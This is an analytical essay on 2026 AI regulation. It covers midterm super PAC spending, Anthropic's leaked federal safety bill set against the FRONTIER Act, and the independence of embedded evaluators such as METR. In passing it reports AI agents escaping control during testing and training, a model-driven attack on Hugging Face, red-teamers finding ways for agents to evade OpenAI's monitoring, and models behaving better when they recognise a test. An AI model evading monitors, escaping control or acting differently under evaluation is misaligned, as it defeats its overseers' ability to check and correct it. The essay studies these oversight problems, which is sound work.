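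Anthropic has since moved toward stricter rules. In June 2026, Amodei proposed that the government be able to block a dangerous model, which goes well beyond anything in SB 53. The proposal makes it harder to accuse Anthropic of wanting only light rules, but it provides more grounds for Miller's accusation than the state laws do.

### Spending on the 2026 midterms

Companies and their executives also spent money to influence who would write the next laws. Much of it went through super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

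Most of this came from two opposing networks. The first, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that would override state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and Greg Brockman of OpenAI and his wife were also large donors. Anthropic is a major backer of the second network, Public First, which wants stronger safeguards.

Anthropic gave Public First Action $40 million in two donations (Earle, 2026, *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress*). Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, describes the recipient as a nonprofit associated with the network and notes that Anthropic barred it from using the money on elections. This restriction matters less than it appears to, because Anthropic's money can cover the group's other expenses and leave more of other donors' money for campaigns. Earle reported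 that Public First Action gave $3 million to a committee backing congressional candidate Alex Bores. Amodei personally gave the network $1 million.

Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act, became the main target. Stan reported that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him in the Democratic primary in June, while Public First spent about $15 million for him. Sledge's analysis of election records put the combined total slightly lower, at $21.3 million, and found that the two networks spent $50.7 million on all the primaries. Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety.

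The campaign against Bores is the clearest evidence for the accusation that AI developers seek light rules. The July article *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes the goal of such spending as blocking state rules and punishing lawmakers who push them. This evidence counts more against Brockman and the investors than against OpenAI, since people can spend their own money on causes their employer does not support. But Brockman is OpenAI's president, and legislators negotiating with the company can hardly ignore what he funds.

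Anthropic's spending is harder to interpret, because a company might fund supporters of regulation either because it sincerely feared AI or because it hoped to burden its rivals. The RAISE Act, the law that made Bores a target, places its main duties on developers of Anthropic's size and spares small ones, so supporting its co-author was a poor way to shut out start-ups. James Andrew Lewis, a former diplomat quoted by Earle, said of the industry, "You get a benefit from regulation because it hinders your competitors". Under the RAISE Act, those competitors would have to be other large developers, such as OpenAI and Google, which can comply at little cost.

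Google and Meta concentrated their spending on California. In *Google and Meta spent big this election cycle*, Johnson and Kimelman (2026) found that technology interests supplied at least 20 percent of the contributions to outside groups spending on the state's legislative races. Anastasakos (2026) reported in *Zuckerberg’s $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn* that Meta had set aside $65 million for the midterms but had received $25 million of it back by mid-October. This spending fits the second accusation, but only part of it may concern AI safety, because both companies also care about data centers, social media and taxes.

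The spending won few contested seats. Sledge found that by late October, only 5 percent of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to competitive races in the general election. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen told him that the companies had underestimated how much people disliked data centers and AI systems they had not asked for. Leading the Future spent $4.8 million, its largest sum in a competitive race, supporting the Republican Darline Graham for Senate in South Carolina. Graham, whose opponent Annie Andrews had called her "Data Center Darline", lost.

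In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, White (2026) found the same pattern in the $250 million that cryptocurrency and AI super PACs spent together. Their candidates won every safe race, but most of their money in competitive races went to losers. Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

Unsuccessful spending can still have influence. A legislator who watched a super PAC spend $8 million against Bores may decide to leave AI legislation to others, and that decision would not show up in any election result. But New York kept its law and Illinois passed a stricter one a month after Bores lost, so the threat did not deter every state legislature. Leading the Future still has just over $20 million, and the national rulebook it wants would override both laws.

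## The federal AI bill Anthropic drafted in 2026

Anthropic, which helped fund the network opposing Leading the Future, also wanted a national law that would override some state laws. It had been showing members of Congress a confidential draft of an AI safety bill. Politico revealed the draft on 16 October 2026, citing three people who knew about the effort, according to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026). Four days later, Gold's *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (2026) described Anthropic, long seen as a promoter of safety, as now on the defensive.

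Anthropic confirmed that the draft was its own. A spokesperson said that it "represents the proposals outlined in Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework", which the company had been promoting to federal and state lawmakers since June, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). But the draft was weaker than the framework in some important respects.

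### What Anthropic proposed in June

Anthropic published the framework on 10 June alongside an essay by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. He argued that it was time to go beyond laws that make companies describe their safety practices. He wanted frontier models to undergo technical testing, as airplanes do under the Federal Aviation Administration. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that the tests would cover cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research.

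Under the framework, developers would publish a risk report at least every six months, report serious security incidents within 15 days, and hire at least one evaluator with no financial ties to them. The Decoder, a technology news site, noted that Anthropic had considered "evaluator shopping", in which a company picks the most lenient evaluator it can find. Anthropic proposed a system for rating evaluators and assigning them to companies. The government would have the power to block risky models.

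The framework also opposed overriding state law unless Congress passed a federal law at least as strong as the framework itself, according to Anthropic's own summary, *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Even then, it called for preemption to be "surgical". Anyone can therefore judge the October draft by a standard Anthropic itself chose.

### The rival bill

Congress already had a bill on the same subject. In July Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act. It developed one part of the Great American AI Act, a broader draft they had released earlier, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.

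The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) puts heavier duties on larger developers. A developer that, over three years, has earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development must publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit of whether it follows that framework. Developers that have earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion must also hire an outside evaluator, licensed by the Commerce Department, to judge whether their precautions are good enough. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, called the bill the most promising proposal so far. He liked that it licenses evaluators instead of writing into law detailed technical standards that would soon go out of date.

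### The two bills compared

| | Anthropic's draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Size of harm | More than $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured | The same |
| Sources of risk | Biological weapons, cyberattacks, and models that evade their developer's control | These, plus chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, and serious crimes a model commits without human oversight |
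| Who may evaluate | Evaluators who register with the Commerce Department and certify themselves | Evaluators licensed by the Commerce Department |
| Who pays the evaluator | The developer may, if the payment does not depend on the result | The developer hires the evaluator, under conflict-of-interest rules that the department writes |
| Warning of imminent danger | Within 72 hours of completing the assessment | Within 72 hours of concluding that the danger exists |
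| Who can suspend a model | A federal judge, if the department asks | The secretary of commerce, with court review later |
| Who can update the standards | Congress | The Commerce Department |
| State laws | Overrides those on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting; also stops states from suspending a model over catastrophic risk | Overrides those on the same three subjects |
| Automated AI research | Specific provisions | No specific provisions, but evaluators must examine a developer's internal use of its models |

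Much of what critics disliked in Anthropic's draft is also in the FRONTIER Act. The two bills have identical harm thresholds, and both let developers pay the people who check them. Both also prevent other federal officials from halting a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, and the FRONTIER Act names the president among those officials.

The thresholds are high in both. The July attack on Hugging Face did little damage, so an official who wanted to suspend the model behind it would have had to argue that its next attack could be far larger. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied to critics that the company had taken its figures from California law and that it was "probably time to re-evaluate" them. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces much of his statement.

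The bills differ most over who controls the evaluators. Hashim (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that Anthropic's draft gives the Commerce Department no power to set standards for evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal think tank, predicted that evaluators would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point".

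Before licensing an evaluator under the FRONTIER Act, the department must find that the evaluator is independent of the AI industry and that its methods are adequate. The department must revoke the license if models the evaluator approved turn out to lack acceptable protection, unless the evaluator had found the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. This gives evaluators a reason to be strict, but developers still choose their own evaluator, and the bill protects licensed evaluators from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe.

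Anthropic had foreseen Bullock's problem in June, when it proposed rating evaluators and assigning them to companies. Self-certification lets companies choose a lenient evaluator. By Anthropic's own condition, a bill with this gap should not have overridden state law.

Both bills give an evaluator 72 hours to warn of a serious danger. The FRONTIER Act would count them from the discovery of the danger, while Anthropic's draft, as Politico described it, would count them from the end of the assessment. If an evaluator discovered a danger in the first week of a two-month assessment, the FRONTIER Act would require a warning within days, but Anthropic's draft would allow the evaluator to finish the assessment first.

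Once Anthropic's rules became law, only Congress could strengthen them. Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that studies how to audit AI developers, told Hashim that a bill that overrides state safety laws should at least "create a federal regulatory regime that can evolve in time". Relying on Congress for updates is a bigger problem for Anthropic because it believes AI progress has doubled in speed. Hashim noted that Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, thinks full recursive self-improvement might arrive in 2027.

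The FRONTIER Act is more flexible in some ways. The department can tighten the requirements for safety frameworks and evaluations, but it can only raise, not lower, the thresholds of computing power, revenue and spending that bring a developer under the law. If better methods let a small company train a dangerous model cheaply, officials could not extend the law to that company without an act of Congress.

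Anthropic's draft is better in some places. Hashim praised its provisions on companies' own security and said that, unlike the FRONTIER Act, it included measures for containment failures and automated AI research. The FRONTIER Act does require developers to explain how they protect their model weights and to report a loss of control within 72 hours, but it has no specific provisions on AI that speeds up AI research, the danger Amodei emphasized in September. Even in Anthropic's draft, automated research is not one of the three risks for which a judge can suspend a model.

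### One dangerous model under both bills

Suppose an evaluator at Maren, a large AI developer, concludes that the company's newest model would probably help outsiders attack several power companies and destroy $3 billion of equipment. Maren disagrees and keeps selling the model. Both bills cover a danger of this size and kind.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the evaluator has 72 hours to refer the matter to the secretary of commerce, who can suspend the model the same day. At this stage the secretary needs only a preliminary determination that the danger is imminent. Maren would normally get a chance to respond and fix the problem first, but the secretary can skip that step by explaining in writing why there is no time. The suspension order takes effect as soon as Maren receives it.

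Maren then has ten days to request a hearing, and the secretary must hold it and decide within 30 days of the request. The secretary must show that adequate evidence supports the suspension. The first order lasts at most 45 days, so to keep the model off the market longer, the secretary must issue a final order with written findings. A final order lasts 90 days, and the secretary can renew it on fresh findings. Once the order is final, Maren can sue in the federal district court in Washington. The judge can overturn the order only if it is arbitrary or otherwise unlawful.

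Under Anthropic's draft, the evaluator finishes the assessment and tells the department within 72 hours. The department must then ask a judge of the same court to suspend the model. According to Hashim, it must make a detailed case separate from the evaluator's, and the judge decides every question "without deference" to either. Maren can keep selling the model until the judge acts.

That could still happen quickly. Cimino said Anthropic wanted courts to move fast in an emergency, as they can when a workplace is dangerous. Mowshowitz pointed out that American workplace safety law lets a judge issue a temporary order without notifying the employer. But he objected to the comparison because a mistake with a frontier model may be impossible to undo. He also noted that the evaluator would probably be the government's only source of information from inside the company. The department would therefore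 have to build an independent case largely from what it heard from the evaluator Maren hired.

The judge would also have to consider how much a suspension would harm Maren, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, who said the draft made him "viscerally angry", pointed out that it does not tell the judge to consider how much harm the public would suffer *without* a suspension.

The omission could matter, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that somebody will use the model for the $3 billion attack during the month a court case takes, so the expected damage is $600 million. If a month's suspension would cost Maren and its customers $400 million, the judge should suspend the model, as would be the case at any probability above about 13 percent. A judge who followed only the draft's list would count the $400 million and might give the $600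 million too little weight. A sensible judge would probably consider both, since the danger is the reason for the case, but Maren's lawyers could cite the list to argue against doing so.

Neither bill deals with a secretary of commerce who does not want to act. The evaluator can send a warning, but nobody can force the secretary to suspend the model or go to court, and the president has called the danger a hoax. Under the FRONTIER Act, a state court could probably still stop Maren under a general law that applies to every business. Anthropic's draft would remove that option. Calvin thought the draft would likely make it harder than it is now to get a court order against a frontier model, which is what the nonprofits that sued in San Francisco in November want.

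Amodei's comparison with aviation also fits the draft poorly. An airliner's manufacturer has to prove that it is safe before the regulator will certify it to fly, whereas Anthropic's draft lets a model stay on sale until the government proves that it is dangerous. The FRONTIER Act does not require certification before release either, but it allows the government to stop a model first and argue the case afterwards.

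### What the draft reveals about motive

Hashim thought Anthropic's business interests had outweighed its concern for safety. The company would certainly gain from the draft, which would give it one set of rules instead of several, let it choose its evaluators freely, and make the government go through a judge to act against its products. It was also about to sell shares. Hashim found the timing especially bad because the FRONTIER Act dates from before the summer's escapes, when politicians cared less about AI safety. He expected stronger state laws soon and feared that a weak federal law would prevent them.

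Another explanation is that Anthropic was afraid of the Trump administration. The Pentagon had blacklisted the company as a supply chain risk, and Anthropic was fighting that decision in court when it published its framework, as The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* noted. An export control directive from the administration had also led Anthropic to take its Mythos and Fable 5 models offline for everyone. Anthropic responded that officials should block a model only through a fair and transparent evaluation. Mowshowitz took the danger of abuse seriously and thought the Fable 5 episode had damaged America's relations with its allies, but he concluded that Anthropic was "more afraid that the government might enforce rules against Anthropic" than worried about whether the government could enforce them against everyone.

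The fear of political abuse is reasonable, because the FRONTIER Act would let a hostile secretary suspend a model for up to 45 days before an ordinary court challenge. At Anthropic's annualized sales rate in May, $47 billion, an order covering everything it sold would have put about $5.8 billion of sales at risk in that time. With that much at stake, a company that feared political abuse and one that cared only about money would both want a judge to decide, so it is hard to tell which concern motivated Anthropic.

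Some clauses are more revealing than the court order. Fear of Washington does not explain why California's courts should lose the power to suspend a model, and it does not easily explain self-certification. A hostile administration could refuse to license evaluators it disliked, but Anthropic could have had an independent body license them or kept its own idea of assigning evaluators. The one-sided list of harms may be the result of careless drafting, but it favors developers.

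A third possibility is that Anthropic believed a stronger bill could not pass. Cimino said some members of Congress were very reluctant to support any safety law that did not limit regulation. He said the draft translated the framework into a bill for a few congressional offices that had asked what one might look like, and that it did not contain everything Anthropic wanted. Amodei's ideas about pacing, for example, were too new to include.

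That defense has some merit, since a modest law that passes may protect people better than a strict one that fails. But it explains the preemption better than it explains the weak rules for evaluators, because the FRONTIER Act combined preemption with stricter rules and already had sponsors from both parties. Anthropic's draft was also an opening offer, since, as Mowshowitz argued, the bill you circulate is what you are asking for. Negotiators usually begin by asking for more than they expect to get, so a weak draft would probably have led to an even weaker law.

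The provisions on security and automated research make it hard to believe that Anthropic cared only about profit, since complying with them would take money and attention. But they would burden Anthropic less than some of its rivals, because its own policy already covers both subjects. The draft therefore cannot settle whether Anthropic's executives sincerely fear AI. It is better evidence of whether they keep their promises. In June, the company said publicly that it would accept preemption only in exchange for a law as strong as its framework, but by September it was privately offering Congress preemption in exchange for a weaker one.

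### After the leak

Anthropic promised to change part of the draft within days. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the draft's wording on preemption was "not precise enough" and that Anthropic would rewrite it. Cimino wanted to make clear that states would keep an important role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating whether a developer can shut down a model. He said the draft already preserved state whistleblower laws and the right to sue for damages under state common law.

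If Anthropic keeps that promise, states could fill the largest gap in its rules for evaluators. Cimino was less definite about the court order. He agreed that "the bar can't be so high that the power never gets used", but defended a meaningful standard of proof and offered only further discussion.

No revised text appears to have become public by early December. Anthropic instead returned to general principles in the second part of Amodei's essay on pacing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists five principles, covering risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside the companies with employee-like access, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier.

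These principles go further than the October draft and in places further than the FRONTIER Act. The act entitles evaluators to see unredacted records and speak to staff on request, but it does not place them permanently inside a company or limit the speed of AI progress. But the June framework sounded stronger than the bill that followed it, so the new principles will be easier to judge once Anthropic has turned them into legislative text.

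The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) has five sponsors, three of them Republicans. In September LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page listed it as pending before the House Committee on Energy and Commerce, and it does not appear to have advanced since. No member of Congress appears to have introduced Anthropic's draft. The FRONTIER Act will lapse if it has not become law when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so its sponsors will probably have to reintroduce it. Anthropic's deadline for its next policy proposal is 15 January 2027.

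## Outside evaluators and penalties

A developer with a conflict of interest could still write credible rules if outsiders checked whether it followed them and penalized it for breaking them. Similarly, most employees report their wages honestly to the tax office, though they would gain by understating them, because their employers also report them and the office can fine anyone whose figures don't match.

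For outside evaluation to be an effective check on an AI developer, evaluators need access to the evidence, the competence to recognize a problem in it, and enough independence to report what they find. Somebody must also have the power to impose consequences.

Weakness in any of these can cancel out strength in the others. Suppose a developer breaks one of its safety rules. To use invented numbers, the evaluators have an 80 percent chance of seeing the relevant records, a 70 percent chance of understanding them if they do, and a 90 percent chance of then reporting the breach. An authority acts on half of such reports. The chance of a penalty is therefore:

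0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.5 ≈ 0.25

If breaking the rule saves the developer $20 million, only a penalty above about $80 million will deter it. If the evaluators are friendly with the company and report only 30 percent of the breaches they understand, the chance of a penalty falls to about 8 percent, and the penalty has to exceed about $240 million. A fine of $1 million, the most California's SB 53 allows for one violation, would not deter this developer even if detection were certain, but bad publicity and lost customers might.

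### Evaluators with desks at Anthropic

The first step of Amodei's plan for pacing AI was to place outside evaluators permanently inside every frontier developer. They would verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess whether its models are aligned. Their work would cover training as well as finished models, which matters because OpenAI's agents escaped in July and September during testing and training. Amodei called this the key step for verifying any promise to slow down, and compared the evaluators to the government supervisors who sometimes work alongside bank employees.

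Anthropic began this step within a week. On 18 September it announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture, whose specialist AI business, Faculty, will test Anthropic's models and safeguards. Each company expects to invest $1 billion or more over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic's share would be about $200 million a year, or 0.4 percent of its annualized revenue in May. On 15 October it announced that it had started giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's. Anthropic supplied the team's six members with equipment and a workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

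Anthropic also works with SecureBio, which specializes in biological risks, and is in early talks with Hugging Face, the victim of the July attack. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as details of training, is commercially sensitive. Evaluators are supposed to see that material and publish reasoned conclusions about it. Under Anthropic's criteria, they should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally.

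Accenture fits those criteria less comfortably than METR does. It helps businesses and governments adopt AI, so it gains when customers trust the technology.

Other developers have given outsiders access for shorter periods. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning. OpenAI later let one researcher from METR and another from Redwood Research, a safety research group, spend three weeks attacking the system that monitors its agents. In September, Altman promised to match Anthropic's permanent access.

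Anthropic's control over what METR publishes has varied. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), but it redacted nothing and the reviewers kept all their conclusions. When METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release, Anthropic could edit METR's summary, and METR approved the final wording. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic has given up its veto for the new team but can still require some redactions.

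In its November reports, METR also had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted something and whether a finding depended on the redacted material. Without that right, readers could not tell a complete report from one missing its most important material.

### The case against METR as a check

METR has admitted that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of those employees. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) cites this admission and argues that an accountant with such ties to a client would have to withdraw from the audit.

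Gyges also examines METR's funding. METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts free use of their models, which could be worth millions of dollars. It also recently received $10 million from a RAND program supported by Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work whose main donors are investors in Anthropic. Coefficient's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy in February and is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. Gyges suspects that the RAND money was meant for METR from the start, but concedes that this is impossible to prove.

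These links give METR's donors and friends a stake in Anthropic's success, but they don't give Anthropic much direct control over METR's budget. METR's *Updates* list new funding commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, seven times the RAND grant. METR also says it mostly used Anthropic's free tokens to analyze data for the assessment itself. Using the tokens this way doesn't amount to taking a bribe, but it would be a problem if Anthropic could withdraw them partway through the assessment.

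Staffing is a harder problem. Gyges puts METR's staff at about 35, while Anthropic employs thousands. Bot Mutiny reported that METR's study of research at Anthropic took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks, or a little over half a year of one person's work. That was enough to examine one question closely, but not to watch a company of Anthropic's size.

Karpf thinks pay will undermine even honest evaluators. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If evaluators earn similar salaries from people invested in Anthropic, they have a conflict of interest. If they earn a fifth as much for similar work alongside Anthropic's staff, they will eventually apply for a job there, and hoping to be hired gives them a reason to be lenient.

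METR's refusal of payment resolves only the first half of that dilemma. A waiting period before evaluators may join a company they have examined would help with the second half. The US Congress passed a similar rule for accountants after the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001. It bars an accounting firm from auditing a company if one of the company's top finance executives worked on its audit for the firm within the previous year. Karpf compares Anthropic's plan to the relationship between Enron and its auditor, Arthur Andersen. The comparison is too harsh on METR, because Andersen earned tens of millions of dollars a year from Enron, but it is a fair warning about commercial evaluators.

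Both critics reject Amodei's comparison with banking. Bank supervisors work for the government, which can fine the bank heavily, and the bank cannot dismiss them. Anthropic wants credit for accepting METR's supervision, but until governments require embedded evaluators, it can withdraw METR's access. Gyges points out that Anthropic could at least have signed a contract giving an auditor enforceable powers beyond the right to publish. Amodei partly agrees, since he wants governments to require embedded evaluators at other developers.

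Anthropic acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, and no settled way to fund them. It also says that it remains responsible for the safety of its models. METR has worked with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, so it would survive losing access to any one of them.

The best reply to doubts about METR's friendships is in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra, who works at METR but was writing for herself, argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that outside scientists can reach their own conclusions and judge the evaluators too. This would make lenient evaluators easier to spot. Readers would still have to trust METR not to lie, but they would not have to trust its judgment.

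Cotra also thinks that talk of verification is premature, because companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to confirm or refute and there is no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape control. Evaluators should therefore work more like researchers testing hypotheses than auditors with a checklist. Even the most competent and independent evaluator cannot certify something that nobody knows how to measure. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, told reporters in October that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

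### What the evaluators found

METR has repeatedly criticized Anthropic in public. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the company's argument that its models posed very little risk of automating research dangerously. The argument relied partly on a survey of Anthropic's staff. METR objected that the survey had too few participants, that its answer options were too coarse, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion based on Anthropic's public report alone, but accepted it because of other evidence, including METR's own tests. It expected Anthropic to revise the report.

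METR had more to object to in the August report. Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its progress, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR could also read a private version, which *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares with the public one. Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below 2. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private figures and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

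Anthropic's public sentence was defensible, but it left out the uncertainty where it mattered most, around a doubling, which is the threshold in the company's policy. Nobody outside the company could have discovered the omission without reading the private version. An employee might have objected, but METR could publish the discrepancy under its own name.

METR published these findings on 5 November, two weeks before Anthropic's record share offering. An evaluator that mainly wanted to please Anthropic would have published at another time or used softer words, so this is good evidence that METR was independent enough to embarrass the company. But in both reviews METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was low. It has not yet had to tell Anthropic that a finished model is too dangerous to release, with billions of dollars in sales at stake.

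Redactions limited that independence. In the main assessment, METR could state its general conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of METR's best evidence for them. METR listed in a table which kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss, but found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

Anthropic's reason for the redactions, that rivals could use the details to speed up, is plausible. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead, and nobody outside can tell which purpose mattered more. Six weeks after Cotra asked for evidence that outsiders could judge, METR asked them to rely on its own judgment in its most important report. Bank supervisors can read a bank's secrets without publishing them and still act on what they learn. A public office with the authority to read METR's unredacted report could do the same for AI.

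Evaluators may also miss what a company chooses not to show them. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's February report relied substantially on evidence the public could not see, and that METR had not reviewed whether the company was right to leave it out. After an earlier pilot in 2025, METR warned that its methods would not withstand a developer trying to game the review. The findings so far therefore come from companies that mostly cooperated.

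Cooperative companies fix some of the problems evaluators find. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, METR reported that its tester and Redwood's found several ways for an agent to avoid OpenAI's monitoring, and that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when the tests began. OpenAI says it now monitors all such runs for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. No regulator had to force this change, but it required little of OpenAI, which had its own reasons to make it after the summer's escapes. A recommendation to delay a profitable model for six months would better test whether advice is enough.

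### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on how to make auditors honest comes from an experiment in Gujarat, a state in western India, which Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Gujarat required certain polluting plants to submit a yearly audit by a private firm. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, much as developers would under Anthropic's draft bill.

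The team worked with the state's pollution regulator on 473 plants over two years. At about half of them, chosen at random, the plant could no longer pick its auditor. Instead, the team assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Other engineers remeasured the pollution at some of the plants without warning the auditor. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

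Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in their smoke, but the repeat measurements showed that 59 percent did. Auditors in the new system were about 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a plant had met the standard. Auditors who worked under both systems reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

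The plants then cut their emissions by about 0.2 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely plants typically differ from the average). Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from an accurate reading because the regulator could close them or cut off their water and electricity.

The experiment suggests that Gyges puts too much weight on friendships and too little on how evaluators get their work. METR meets one of the Gujarat conditions, since Anthropic doesn't pay it. But Anthropic invited METR, and nobody repeats METR's measurements. If developers had to accept whichever evaluator a public office assigned, evaluators couldn't win business by being lenient.

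Gujarat's results may not carry over to AI, however. An engineer can measure a chimney's emissions with a probe and compare them with a legal limit, and a second engineer should get nearly the same number. Evaluators have no such instrument for misalignment, and some models can recognize a test and behave better during it. Two honest teams could therefore disagree, and a developer could dismiss the worse result as a mistake. Random assignment also needs a pool of competent auditors, which frontier AI largely lacks, although India had one. Finally, the experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show whether random assignment would work without central payment or repeat measurements.

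### Chemical plants and nuclear reactors

The American chemical industry tried to improve itself without penalties. In 1984 a gas leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the industry's reputation worldwide. In 1989 the main American trade association launched Responsible Care, a code of safety and environmental practice that every member had to adopt. During its first decade, no outside body verified that members followed the code, and the association did not expel those that fell short.

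Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the program in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), using plants' reported toxic emissions from 1987 to 1996. They found that members tended to be dirtier than comparable companies when they joined, and then improved more slowly than companies outside the program. They concluded that self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit sanctions, because poor performers can join for the reputation and change little.

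Voluntary AI safety frameworks resemble Responsible Care in that a company can adopt one for its reputation and later weaken it. Frontier AI developers are few and well known, so it is harder for one of them to go unnoticed than for a chemical company. But King and Lenox could detect Responsible Care's failure only because federal law made plants report their emissions to a public database. AI developers have no equivalent, so a voluntary program could fail in the same way without outsiders being able to measure it.

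Nuclear power companies had more success with a program backed by penalties. In 1979, after the accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. Teams that include staff from other utilities inspect and grade each plant about every two years. The grades are not public, but the heads of the other utilities see them, and the industry's mutual insurer considers them when setting premiums. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a federal agency, keeps its own inspectors at the plants and can shut down a reactor.

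The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows how much the institute depended on the regulator. Joseph Rees recounts in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) that the institute had criticized the plant's management for years without much effect. In 1987 the regulator closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The institute then wrote a scathing letter to the utility's board, and the utility's top executives soon left. Pressure from other companies worked once the regulator had shown that ignoring it could lead to a shutdown.

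The institute's secrecy is also relevant to METR's redactions. Its inspectors could speak frankly because the public would not read their reports, and the public could tolerate this because the commission did its own inspections. Anthropic has confidential outside review, but no public agency inspects it as the commission inspected the plants.

Rees's title refers to the utilities' fear that an accident at one plant would turn the public against all of them. Amodei appeals to a similar fear when he urges every developer to act as if the attack on Hugging Face had happened to it. But most utilities at the time were local monopolies and could teach each other safer methods without losing customers, whereas Anthropic fears that what METR learned would help its rivals. Insurers are also less help here, since Anthropic itself says they might be unable to cover a catastrophe.

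### When checks need penalties behind them

*Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses game theory to study how checks and penalties work together. In its model, a developer earns *b* when a customer uses its product. Making the product safe costs the developer *c*, and an institution such as a regulator imposes a penalty *v* on a developer that sells an unsafe one. Customers can pay to check the product and stop using it if it is unsafe.

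If customers never check, a safe developer earns *b* − *c* each round and an unsafe one earns *b* − *v*. The safe developer earns more only when *v* is greater than *c*. If customers check and leave after one bad experience, an unsafe developer makes one sale in *r* rounds, so it earns (*b* − *v*)/*r* per round on average. The table uses invented values of 10 for *b*, 3 for *c* and 10 for *r*.

| Customers | Penalty | Safe developer earns per round | Unsafe developer earns per round |
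|---|---|---|---|
| Check every time | 1 | 7 | 0.9 |
| Never check | 1 | 7 | 9 |
| Never check | 4 | 7 | 6 |

Vigilant customers make safety profitable even when the penalty is small. But customers who keep finding safe products have a reason to stop paying for checks, and unsafe products then become profitable again. Bashir and colleagues found that AI became both safe and widely used when the penalty exceeded the extra cost of safety and checks were cheap enough for customers to run at least occasionally.

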